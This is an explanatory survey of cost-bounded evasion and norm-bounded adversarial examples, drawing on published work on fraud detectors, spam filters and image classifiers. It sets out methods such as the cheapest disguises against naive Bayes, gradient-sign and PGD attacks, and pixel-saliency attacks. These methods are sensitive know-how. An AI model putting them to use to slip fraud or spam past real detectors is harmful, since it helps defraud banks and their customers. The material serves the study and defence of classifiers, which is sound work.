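# Cost-bounded manipulation of inputs at test time and its relation to adversarial examples

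## Basic definitions and a worked example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, emails into spam and ordinary mail, or loan applicants into good and bad risks. The people affected often want a different answer, and many can get one by altering the input. For example, a spammer can reword a message, and a card thief can order from a different device. Researchers call it evasion when someone changes the input to a model already in use, but not its training data, to get a different decision.

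Evasion usually has a cost, whether in money, time or a weaker sales pitch, and work on cost-bounded manipulation assumes that this cost limits what an evader will do. The far better-known research on adversarial examples limits the size of the change instead. It considers changes that are small by a mathematical measure of length, typically small enough that a person looking at a picture would miss them. Both lines of work study the same act and share most of their mathematics, but they differ in which changes they treat as a concern for the defender.

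### The parts of the problem

A bank's fraud detector takes as input a feature vector, which is a list of a payment's measured properties. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give a toy example with two features, the amount and the device. The fraudster starts from a source input x, a payment of $200 sent from an Android phone, and alters the entries until the detector lets it through. The altered version is x'.

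A cost function c(x, x') gives the cost of turning x into x', and the budget B is the most the fraudster can or will spend on one input. The fraudster is limited to the feasible set, which contains every x' that costs no more than B and obeys the rules of the domain (for example, an amount must be positive).

Kireev and colleagues require only that a cost function be zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. It can therefore assign a cost to switching from Android to iPhone, a change with no ordinary length. It also need not be symmetric. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) assigns each feature one cost per unit of increase and another per unit of decrease, and the total cost is the sum over features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, assign an infinite cost to changing a feature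 that the manipulator must leave as it is.

### The cheapest change and the most damaging one

The manipulator's problem comes in two forms. In the minimum-cost form, the manipulator looks for the cheapest change that flips the decision:

> minimise c(x, x') subject to F(x') ≠ F(x),

where F is the classifier's decision and x' ranges over the inputs that the rules of the domain permit. The lowest price is the minimal evasion cost of x. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined it, under the name "minimal adversarial cost", with spam filters in mind, the setting in which such cost models began.

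When features take only a few values, a computer can find this minimum exactly. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) uses uniform-cost search. The algorithm keeps a queue of partly altered inputs ordered by cost, removes the one with the lowest cost and checks the classifier's decision on it. If the decision has not flipped, the algorithm adds every input that one more single-feature edit can produce within the budget. The first flip it finds has the minimum cost, because the search has already checked everything that costs less. If the queue empties without a flip, no evasion exists within the budget.

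In the budget form, the manipulator has a fixed sum to spend and does as much damage with it as possible:

> maximise loss(f(x'), y) subject to c(x, x') ≤ B.

Here f(x') is the score behind the decision, y is the correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the score moves further to the wrong side. Replacing the cost constraint with a limit on the length of the change gives the standard problem of the adversarial-examples literature. Kireev and colleagues present the two problems side by side, and they differ only in the constraint. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) recommends that an attacker aim for a confident error rather than one that barely changes the decision. The extra margin helps if the attacker has misjudged the model.

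The two forms are closely tied because a manipulator with budget B can flip the decision exactly when the minimal evasion cost is at most B. A list of minimal evasion costs therefore gives a model's robust accuracy (the share of inputs it still gets right under the worst permitted change) at every budget. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) separates stability, where no permitted change moves the decision, from robustness, where the decision is also correct. The definition includes correctness because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable but useless.

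The budget form is practical for defenders because it fits into adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs manipulated against it. Kireev and colleagues chose it partly so that they could reuse tools built for norms.

### Norms, and norms as prices

The Lp norms are the usual measures of the length of a change δ = x' − x. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines the Lp norm as the p-th root of the sum of the |δᵢ|ᵖ. Four cases matter here, and the change (3, −4, 0) shows how they differ. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 7. Its L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is 5. Its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change, is 4. Its L0 norm, the number of features changed, is 2. (L0 is called a norm but strictly isn't one, since doubling a change does not double its L0 value.) A norm-bounded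 perturbation is a change whose norm is at most a fixed number ε.

Limits on the L0, L-infinity or L1 norm of a change to an input can all be expressed as cost budgets. In the model used by Calzavara and colleagues, a manipulator can move a feature anywhere within a given interval at a fixed cost, as long as the total cost stays within the budget. If every cost is 1 and every interval is unlimited, a budget of 5 allows exactly the changes that affect five features or fewer, which is an L0 limit. For an L-infinity limit, every cost is again 1, each interval runs from −ε to +ε, and the budget equals the total number of features, so only the intervals restrict the change. The L1 norm is the total cost when every feature costs 1 per unit of change.

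*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti et al., 2021) observes that a cost function and a budget determine a set of permitted moves. Conversely, any set of permitted moves can be written as a cost function that assigns zero cost to the moves in the set and infinite cost to all others. The formalism therefore doesn't determine which changes to count. That depends on the costs chosen, and even three features are enough to make choosing them a problem.

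### A detector with three features

Suppose the bank's detector reduces each payment to three risk ratings: a for the card, b for the email domain and c for the device. (The letter c without brackets is a feature; the cost function is always written with brackets.) The score is 3a + 2b + c, and the detector clears a payment when the score is at most 6. A fraudster's payment has ratings (2, 1, 1), so its score is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, and the fraudster must lower it by at least 3 for the payment to clear.

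Lowering all three ratings by 0.5 removes 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 points, and no smaller uniform change is enough, so the minimum in L-infinity is 0.5. The smallest L2 change is perpendicular to the boundary, so it lowers the ratings in proportion to their weights, by 9/14, 6/14 and 3/14, for a length of 3/√14, or about 0.80. L1 adds up the changes, so it is best to change only the feature with the largest weight. Lowering a by 1 is enough, so the minimum in L1 is 1.

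Suppose a one-unit change to the card rating costs 10 dollars, perhaps because the fraudster has to buy a better stolen card, while a one-unit change to the email or device rating costs 1 dollar. The L1-optimal change alters only the card rating and costs 10 dollars. The cheapest evasion lowers only b, by 1.5, and costs 1.50 dollars, but it takes b to −0.5. If ratings cannot go below zero, the fraudster instead lowers b to 0, which removes 2 points for 1 dollar, and c to 0, which removes the last point for another dollar, for a total of 2 dollars.

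| What the fraudster minimises | Change in (a, b, c) | Minimum | Bill in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 6.00 |
| L2 | (−0.64, −0.43, −0.21) | about 0.80 | 7.07 |
| L1 | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 10.00 |
| Dollars | (0, −1.5, 0) | 1.50 dollars | 1.50 |
| Dollars, no rating below zero | (0, −1, −1) | 2 dollars | 2.00 |

The two-dollar change has an L1 length of 2, twice the minimum. A defender who considered only changes of L1 length up to 1.5 would guard against the ten-dollar evasion but miss the two-dollar one. An L0 limit of one feature has the same effect because, with the floor at zero, only the card rating can remove 3 points by itself.

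### The formula behind the numbers

For a linear classifier with weights w and threshold T, one formula gives the first four minima in the table:

> minimum cost of reaching the boundary = |w·x − T| / ‖w‖\*

The numerator is how far the score still has to move, which Lowd and Meek call the gap. Here it is 3. The denominator is the dual norm of the weights, which Faghri and colleagues define as the largest absolute value of w·z when z has length at most 1. This is the most that a change of length 1 can move the score. A change of length L can therefore move the score by at most L times the dual norm, so closing the gap takes a length of at least the gap divided by the dual norm. A change in the best direction takes exactly that length.

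The dual of an Lp norm is the Lq norm with q = p/(p − 1), so L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other and L2 is its own dual. For the weights (3, 2, 1), an L-infinity limit uses their L1 norm, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and 3/6 is 0.5. An L2 limit uses their L2 norm, √14. An L1 limit uses their L-infinity norm, which is the largest weight, 3, and 3/3 is 1. L0 has no dual norm and requires a direct count.

When each feature has a dollar price and the prices add up, the total cost is a weighted L1 norm with the prices as its weights. The dual norm is then the largest ratio of a feature's model weight to its price. In the example, the card yields 3/10 of a point per dollar, the email domain 2 points and the device 1. The fraudster picks b because three points cost only 1.50 dollars at 2 points per dollar. Lowd and Meek give the general rule that only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost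 should be changed, since the same movement costs more with any other feature.

All of this mathematics was already known. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. Sundaram and colleagues restate the distance formula in terms of manipulation cost and call it widely known.

The floor at zero breaks the formula because a fraudster moving in the best direction hits the floor before reaching the boundary, so 1.50 dollars is only a lower bound on the true price. The fraudster can still change features in order from the best ratio to the worst, but this can fail when features take only separate values, such as a whole number of devices. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) show that finding the cheapest set of such changes is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast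 in every case. To work around this, they round each feature's contribution to whole steps and build a table of the cheapest way to lower the total by each number of steps.

Many classifiers have curved boundaries. For image classifiers, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the boundary with a flat approximation at the current point, takes the step given by the formula, and repeats until the label changes. The total change to the input is not guaranteed to be the smallest that alters the label, but in the paper's experiments it was usually smaller than the changes found by earlier methods.

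### Three things called cost

So far cost has meant what the manipulator pays. The payment need not be money. For Lowd and Meek's spammer the source input is the email that sells best, and every edit loses some sales, with the product's name dearer to remove than most words. But papers in this field also speak of costs when they mean what the manipulator stands to gain or what an error costs the defender, and it is easy to lose track. Dalvi and colleagues give each quantity its own symbol. W is the manipulator's payment for a change, U_A is what a decision is worth to the manipulator, and U_C is what it is worth to the defender, with errors counting as negative. (They have a fourth as well, V, the price the defender pays to measure a feature.)

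In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary alters an input only if the cheapest evasion costs less than it brings in. A fraudster who would gain $1.80 from the payment above evades only if ratings can go negative. Kireev and colleagues set the budget for each input at its gain minus τ, the smallest profit the manipulator will accept, so a fraudster can spend more on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. The manipulator's best response to a known classifier is the option with the greatest gain minus cost, which is often to leave the input unchanged.

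The defender's loss is separate from the attacker's costs and gains. A bank that blocks an honest customer loses business, but no fraudster gains from it. "Cost-sensitive" learning usually refers to losses of this kind, and a cost-sensitive classifier may ignore manipulation entirely.

### What the manipulator knows, and whether the truth changes

In the example above, the fraudster knows the weights. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both the attacker and the defender have this knowledge, and concede that this is unlikely in practice. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* divides what an attacker might know into how real objects are converted to features, the trained model, and feedback from the model. Kireev and colleagues let their attacker submit inputs and see the score, while Lowd and Meek's attacker sees only the decision. Nelson and colleagues point out that a spammer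 can learn the decision by opening an account with the mail provider and sending messages to that account.

An attacker can learn a good deal about a classifier from its decisions alone. If the fraudster in the example could submit any ratings, lowering them one at a time from the source would flip the decision at a drop of 1 in a, 1.5 in b or 3 in c. The weights are inversely proportional to these drops, so their ratio is 3 to 2 to 1. A fraudster who also knows the price of changing each rating can work out that b is the one to change. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for linear classifiers with continuous features relies on line searches of this sort. Nelson and colleagues later showed that, for a wider family of classifiers, an attacker can get close to the cheapest evasion without reconstructing the boundary.

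A change that flips the decision may or may not change the true label. A fraudulent payment, for example, is still fraudulent when it comes from a new device. Sundaram and colleagues assume that manipulation alters the features but never the true label, which distinguishes gaming from real improvement, such as a loan applicant paying off a debt. Researchers working on images try to preserve the true label by keeping changes too small to affect what a person sees. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement and count an altered input as an attack if it is feasible, affordable and achieves the manipulator's goal, even if its true label has changed.

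## The case for norm-bounded perturbations

Since 2013, most research on evasion has limited the norm of a change and ignored its cost to the attacker. This practice comes from image classification, where a limit on the norm, unlike a limit on cost, can ensure that a change is too small to see. The altered picture then still shows what the original did, so a classifier that labeled the original correctly and labels the altered version differently has made an error. Nobody needs to look at the altered picture to confirm this.

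### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that had seemed safe, namely that a network which recognises objects well will not change its answer over an invisible difference. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that produced that label:

> minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

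This is the minimum-cost problem with Euclidean length as the cost and a particular wrong answer as the goal. It is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser to find approximate solutions. Their networks included AlexNet, which recognises objects in photographs, and several smaller ones that read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

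Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different images. The errors were therefore not specific to one training run, and an attacker might not need access to the target model.

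### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave much like linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker can change each of n features by at most ε. To raise a linear classifier's score as much as possible, the attacker increases every feature with a positive weight by ε and decreases every feature with a negative weight by ε. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. (Since m × n is the L1 norm of the weights, this is the dual-norm formula again.) The L-infinity norm of the change is ε however many features there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number.

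In the bank's three-feature detector the weights add up to 6, so changing every rating by 0.007 moves the score by at most 0.042, but the fraudster needs 3 points. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gives them weights of average size 0.1, the same change of 0.007 per value can move the score by 0.007 × 0.1 × 150,528, or about 105. Random changes of that size are a poor attack because they mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, random signs typically move the score by only 0.007 × 0.1 × √150,528, or about 0.27.

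For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to fool GoogLeNet, another object recogniser, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They also justified the limit without assuming an attacker. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to differences below that precision.

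### Training against the worst case

The method also made adversarial training cheap enough to use. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the aim of such training as a single objective:

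> minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the vector of network parameters, L is the loss, and S is the set of permitted changes, which in their experiments contains every change with L-infinity norm at most ε. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem in its budget form. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change.

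To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point at which every pixel is within ε of its original value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has strayed further than ε to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
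5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

During training, the defender runs this attack on each batch of images and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε equal to 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step attack. The same network design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training.

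PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Training with the single-step method worked poorly at large ε, because networks learned to resist that attack but remained defenceless against PGD.

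S can also be the set of changes that a fraudster can afford, but whether a model trained with a norm-bounded S resists those changes is a separate empirical question.

### Counting changed pixels

Limits on the number of changed features most resemble the budgets in the first section. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents an attack of this kind that makes a digit classifier read, for example, a 0 as a 7. In each round, the attack computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's output for each class. It uses the results to build a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its usefulness to the attacker. A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the output for the target class or raise the combined output for the other classes. Otherwise, its score is the increase in the target class's output multiplied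 by the decrease in the combined output for the others.

Few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack looks for the best pair, in which one pixel can make up for a flaw in the other. It sets both to full brightness, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network gives the target answer or the number of altered pixels reaches a cap. For a 784-pixel digit, a cap of 10% allows 39 rounds of two pixels each. Papernot and colleagues succeeded in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 per image.

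Like any L0 limit, the cap does not limit the size of each change. A pixel can go from black to white, the largest possible change in L-infinity, which can leave visible specks. The same count applies equally well to words added to an email or permissions declared by an app, but it does not account for some of these edits costing more than others.

### What a precise limit offers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defends norm limits while conceding that they match real threats poorly. It first argues that a norm makes claims testable. If a defender claims that no change of L2 length up to 1.5 fools a model on a given image, one counterexample refutes the claim. A norm also gives a precise meaning, at least in principle, to the average loss under the worst permitted change and the average length of the smallest change that fools the model. Researchers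 can compare defences directly by using the same dataset and the same limit ε.

Some reasons for studying worst cases do not involve an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it. They also treat robustness as a measure of how far machine perception is from human perception, since people cope easily with changes that reduce a classifier to guessing.

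Their argument about security is more contentious. They accept that a model that withstands norm-bounded changes may still fall to a realistic attacker, but argue that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail against realistic threats too. If so, norm robustness is a sensible first test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point, calling norm robustness a necessary but not sufficient condition.

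### Attackers who need not be subtle

The guide by Carlini and colleagues followed a sharp critique of the whole approach. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes small. (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers.) They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

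| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed undetectably | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past face recognition and guards |
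| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service whose attackers needed changes too small for people to notice, and found no compelling case. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but they can give it up when it gets in the way. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers will tolerate the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

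Norms are also a poor measure of subtlety. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm. Gilmer and colleagues made large changes to only the background of MNIST digits, which left the digits easy to read. This attack succeeded every time against the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best available within its norm limit.

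Their remaining objection is that many defended models make more mistakes on unaltered inputs, so even an attacker who just keeps submitting ordinary images has a better chance against them. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. Gilmer and colleagues report, using a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, that one defence beats an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the assumed norm-bounded attack. If a defence loses A points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points on attacked ones, the two models do equally well when attackers supply a share A/(A + G) of the inputs. A threshold of 7.1% therefore means that the defence gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost otherwise. Such a defence is worthwhile for a spam filter under constant attack, but not for an app that sorts holiday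 photographs.

### When the sensitive feature cannot move

The "almost certainly" claim is sound if the attacker can make every change within the norm limit. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, so they can make any small perturbation that defeats the model. Someone trying to evade a bank's fraud detector may control only some of the features, so some small perturbations may be unavailable to them.

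Suppose the card rating a in the three-feature example depends on years of account history that the fraudster cannot alter. A payment rated (2.5, 1, 1) scores 7.5 + 2 + 1 = 10.5, which is 4.5 points above the threshold of 6. Lowering all three ratings by 4.5/6 = 0.75 would bring the score down to the threshold and clear the payment, so the model fails a test with an L-infinity limit of 0.75. But the fraudster can only lower b and c to zero, which leaves a score of 7.5. That is still above the threshold, and no budget would let the fraudster lower it further.

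The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. If the card rating has a weight of 300 and a payment sits 4 points above the threshold, a uniform change of 4/303, or about 0.013, would flip the decision, so the model is extremely fragile by the norm. But the fraudster can still remove only 3 points, which is too few to get the payment through.

Making such a model pass the norm test could even do harm. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a simple linear model, training against L-infinity changes penalises the L1 norm of the weights. This penalty applies to the weight on the card rating as much as to any other, although the rating is the bank's best protection. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that malware detectors may remain useful despite their errors if they rely on features that are costly to alter.

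The claim therefore holds when the attacker controls the whole input but can fail otherwise. Carlini and colleagues partly allow for this by advising researchers to fit the distance measure to the task and suggesting L0 for binary features. A defender could also apply a norm only to the features the attacker can change, but would first have to identify them, which is already a judgement about cost.

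Researchers seldom dwell on the choice of an Lp norm. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, describe Lp norms as increasingly controversial, especially outside images, but use them because existing attacks do. Even for images, the usual values of p are mostly defaults. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values of p from 1 to 2 and found that those between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

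### Progress on the benchmark

Shared limits have at least made it possible to measure progress. The main leaderboard, RobustBench, scores image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used. The model's training data included 300 million added synthetic images. The 45.8% accuracy from 2017 was measured with a weaker attack, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between 45.8% and 73.71%.

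That record dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the model first, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the leaderboard has no model newer than 2024. Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best on RobustBench is 42.66%. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Bunzel gives 62.12%, with a perturbation limit half as large.

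All these figures are upper bounds, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, because a stronger attack may lower them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and ran it on 49 published defences, they measured lower robustness than originally reported for all but one. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it reduced the figure to 73.10%.

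Defended models still lose accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with undefended models of the same or similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.50%, which is 5.82 points above the leading robust model. If the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, the two models have equal overall accuracy when about 7.3% of images are attacked (5.82/(5.82 + 73.71)). For the ImageNet model, which trails the best undefended one by 12.2 points, the figure is about 16%.

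Rando and colleagues consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they partly blame careless evaluation. They still count the norm ball as an advantage that newer research lacks. Research on making language models produce harmful text has no comparable limit on what an attacker may type, so it has no common scale for comparing defences.

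## The case for pricing each feature change

Spam researchers were studying evasion about nine years before Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in image classifiers, and they limited the attacker by cost. A spammer doesn't mind visible changes to a message, as long as the message still sells the product and the changes cost less than a delivered message earns.

### A game between a filter and a spammer

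Dalvi and colleagues set out the first formal model of this contest in 2004. Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation, so operators kept rebuilding their filters by hand. Learning methods that track gradual changes in data did not solve this, because they do not account for changes that depend on the filter.

In the model, the defender chooses a classifier and the spammer chooses how to alter each spam message. The spammer's payoff is the value of the filter's decision minus the cost of every feature changed. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change costs either one unit or an infinite amount, but finding equilibria is infeasible in general. Ten yes-or-no features already allow 1,024 different messages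 and 2^1024 different classifiers, a number with 309 digits.

They therefore studied a short sequence of moves. The defender trains an ordinary filter on untampered mail, the spammer finds the best disguise against it, and the defender then builds a second filter that accounts for those disguises.

### The cheapest disguise as a knapsack problem

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. It compares how often each word appears in spam and in genuine email, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios. A word found in 8% of spam and 1% of genuine email adds ln 8, or about 2.1, to a message's score. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much worse it is to block a genuine email than to let spam through. Because the score is a sum, each edit lowers it by a fixed amount regardless of the spammer's other edits.

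Suppose a spammer must lower a message's score by 6 and has three possible edits. Rewriting the subject line lowers the score by 6 and costs 4, misspelling the product's name lowers it by 4 and costs 2, and adding a greeting lowers it by 3 and costs 3. A spammer who chooses the edit with the largest reduction per unit of cost misspells the name first. The score must still fall by 2, so the spammer then rewrites the subject line, which has the next-best ratio. The total cost is 6, although rewriting the subject line alone would have been enough and would have cost 4.

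This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing whole items to reach the best total. Dalvi and colleagues solve it by dynamic programming, the table-building method mentioned earlier. For the example, the table below gives the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least 1, 2 and so on up to 6 points, as more edits become available.

| Edits available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
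|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none | none |
| Misspelling, greeting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Misspelling, greeting, subject line | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each entry is the cost of the cheaper of two options. The spammer can ignore the newest edit, at the cost shown in the row above, or use it, at its own cost plus that of whatever reduction remains. For the last entry, ignoring the subject line costs 5, while using it costs 4 and leaves nothing more to remove. The computation grows with the number of points to remove times the number of possible feature values, so it stays manageable when the scores are not too finely divided.

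If delivery is worth 5, the spammer gains by sending the disguised message at a cost of 4. A defender who used the ratio would estimate the cost at 6 and wrongly consider the message safe. The ratio can still rule out evasion in some cases. If delivery is worth 2.5, even the best rate of 2 points per unit of cost removes at most 5 points, so no disguise is worthwhile. Dalvi and colleagues use this check to skip such messages without filling in the table.

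### Working back to the original message

The second filter has to decide whether a message x' is spam, knowing that a spammer may have disguised it. Tampering leaves the probability of x' among ordinary emails unchanged but alters its probability among spam:

> P_A(x' | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x'.

The sum includes x' itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered, either because it already passes the filter or because no change that would get it past the filter is worth the cost.

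Suppose x' has a probability of 4 in a million among ordinary emails and 1 in a million among untouched spam. If spam and ordinary email are equally common, the ordinary filter calculates that x' is four times as likely to be genuine as spam. But suppose x' is also the lowest-cost disguise for two other spam messages, with probabilities of 6 and 5 in a million. The probability of x' among spam is then 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 in a million, so x' is three times as likely to be spam as genuine.

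Checking every possible original message would take far too long, but the filter can narrow the search because the spammer picks the lowest-cost disguise. That disguise contains no unnecessary edits, so undoing any one of them must push the score back over the threshold. If x' is the lowest-cost disguise for some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for every partly edited version between the two. The filter can therefore start with messages one edit away from x', keep those for which x' is the lowest-cost disguise, and consider larger combinations of only those edits. In practice, the one-edit messages alone gave a good enough estimate. The shortcut relies on costs obeying the triangle inequality, which means that changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

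### Results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Getting a spam message through was worth 20 to the simulated spammer, and adding a word cost 1, so the spammer would add at most 20 words. In a second scenario, each added character cost 0.1. In a third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary at a cost of 1 each. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed when blocking a genuine email was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

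| Spammer's method | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 synonym swaps | 408 | 164 |

When the attacker added words, naive Bayes missed every spam message, while the second filter did about as well as naive Bayes had without an attacker. Synonym swaps were harder to counter, but the second filter caught 317 of the 481 messages.

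The attack even reduced false alarms. Naive Bayes blocked two genuine emails, whereas the second filter blocked none when the spammer added words or characters and one when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. A spammer who can disguise an obvious spam message rarely sends it unaltered, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is more likely to be genuine.

These results are close to the best case for the defender. The second filter used the simulated spammer's exact prices and gains, and the spammer assumed that the defender was still using plain naive Bayes. The training data were also free of tampering.

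*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the known prices and gains with probability distributions. Its method still sums over possible originals but weights each one by the chance that the attacker would turn it into x'. To estimate that chance, the method repeatedly draws the attacker's costs, gains and beliefs at random, solves the attacker's problem, and counts how often x' is the best choice. In the example above, suppose the attacker would turn the two disguised originals into x' with chances of 50% and 20%. The total for spam falls from 12 to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 in a million, which still exceeds the 4 in a million for ordinary mail.

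The attacker's beliefs are hard to model with this method. The attacker's choice depends on how likely they think the filter is to block each version, which in turn depends on what they think the defender expects them to do. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress at the level where the defender has no more information, and use a deliberately vague distribution there.

### When both sides keep adapting

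Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and designed disguises against that model, and then the defender updated the filter. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round. But when the spammer could only add words, the defender's results eventually alternated between two values instead of settling on one.

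The cause is a cycle in which the spammer adds the words that look most innocent, making them common in spam. The next model therefore counts them as evidence of spam, and the spammer drops them. Once they have disappeared from spam, they look innocent again, and the spammer goes back to using them.

Dalvi and colleagues left open what an equilibrium would look like in general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) argues that the defender needs to choose between classifiers at random. It also finds that the defender's thresholds should depend on how much the attacker gains from an attack. The shape of logistic regression's boundary, by contrast, does not depend on the attacker's goals.

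### Learning to evade by trial and error

The spammer in that model knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic and asked how low an attacker could keep the cost of evading a filter by sending it test messages and seeing which ones it blocked. The attacker starts with one blocked message, one message that passes and the cost of every change, and tries to find a passing message whose cost is close to the minimum. The number of tests must be at most polynomial in the problem's size.

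An attacker can't always find the lowest-cost message that gets past a filter. If a filter passes only two of the messages its yes-or-no features can describe, an attacker who knows the higher-cost one can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Linear classifiers such as naive Bayes are much easier to evade.

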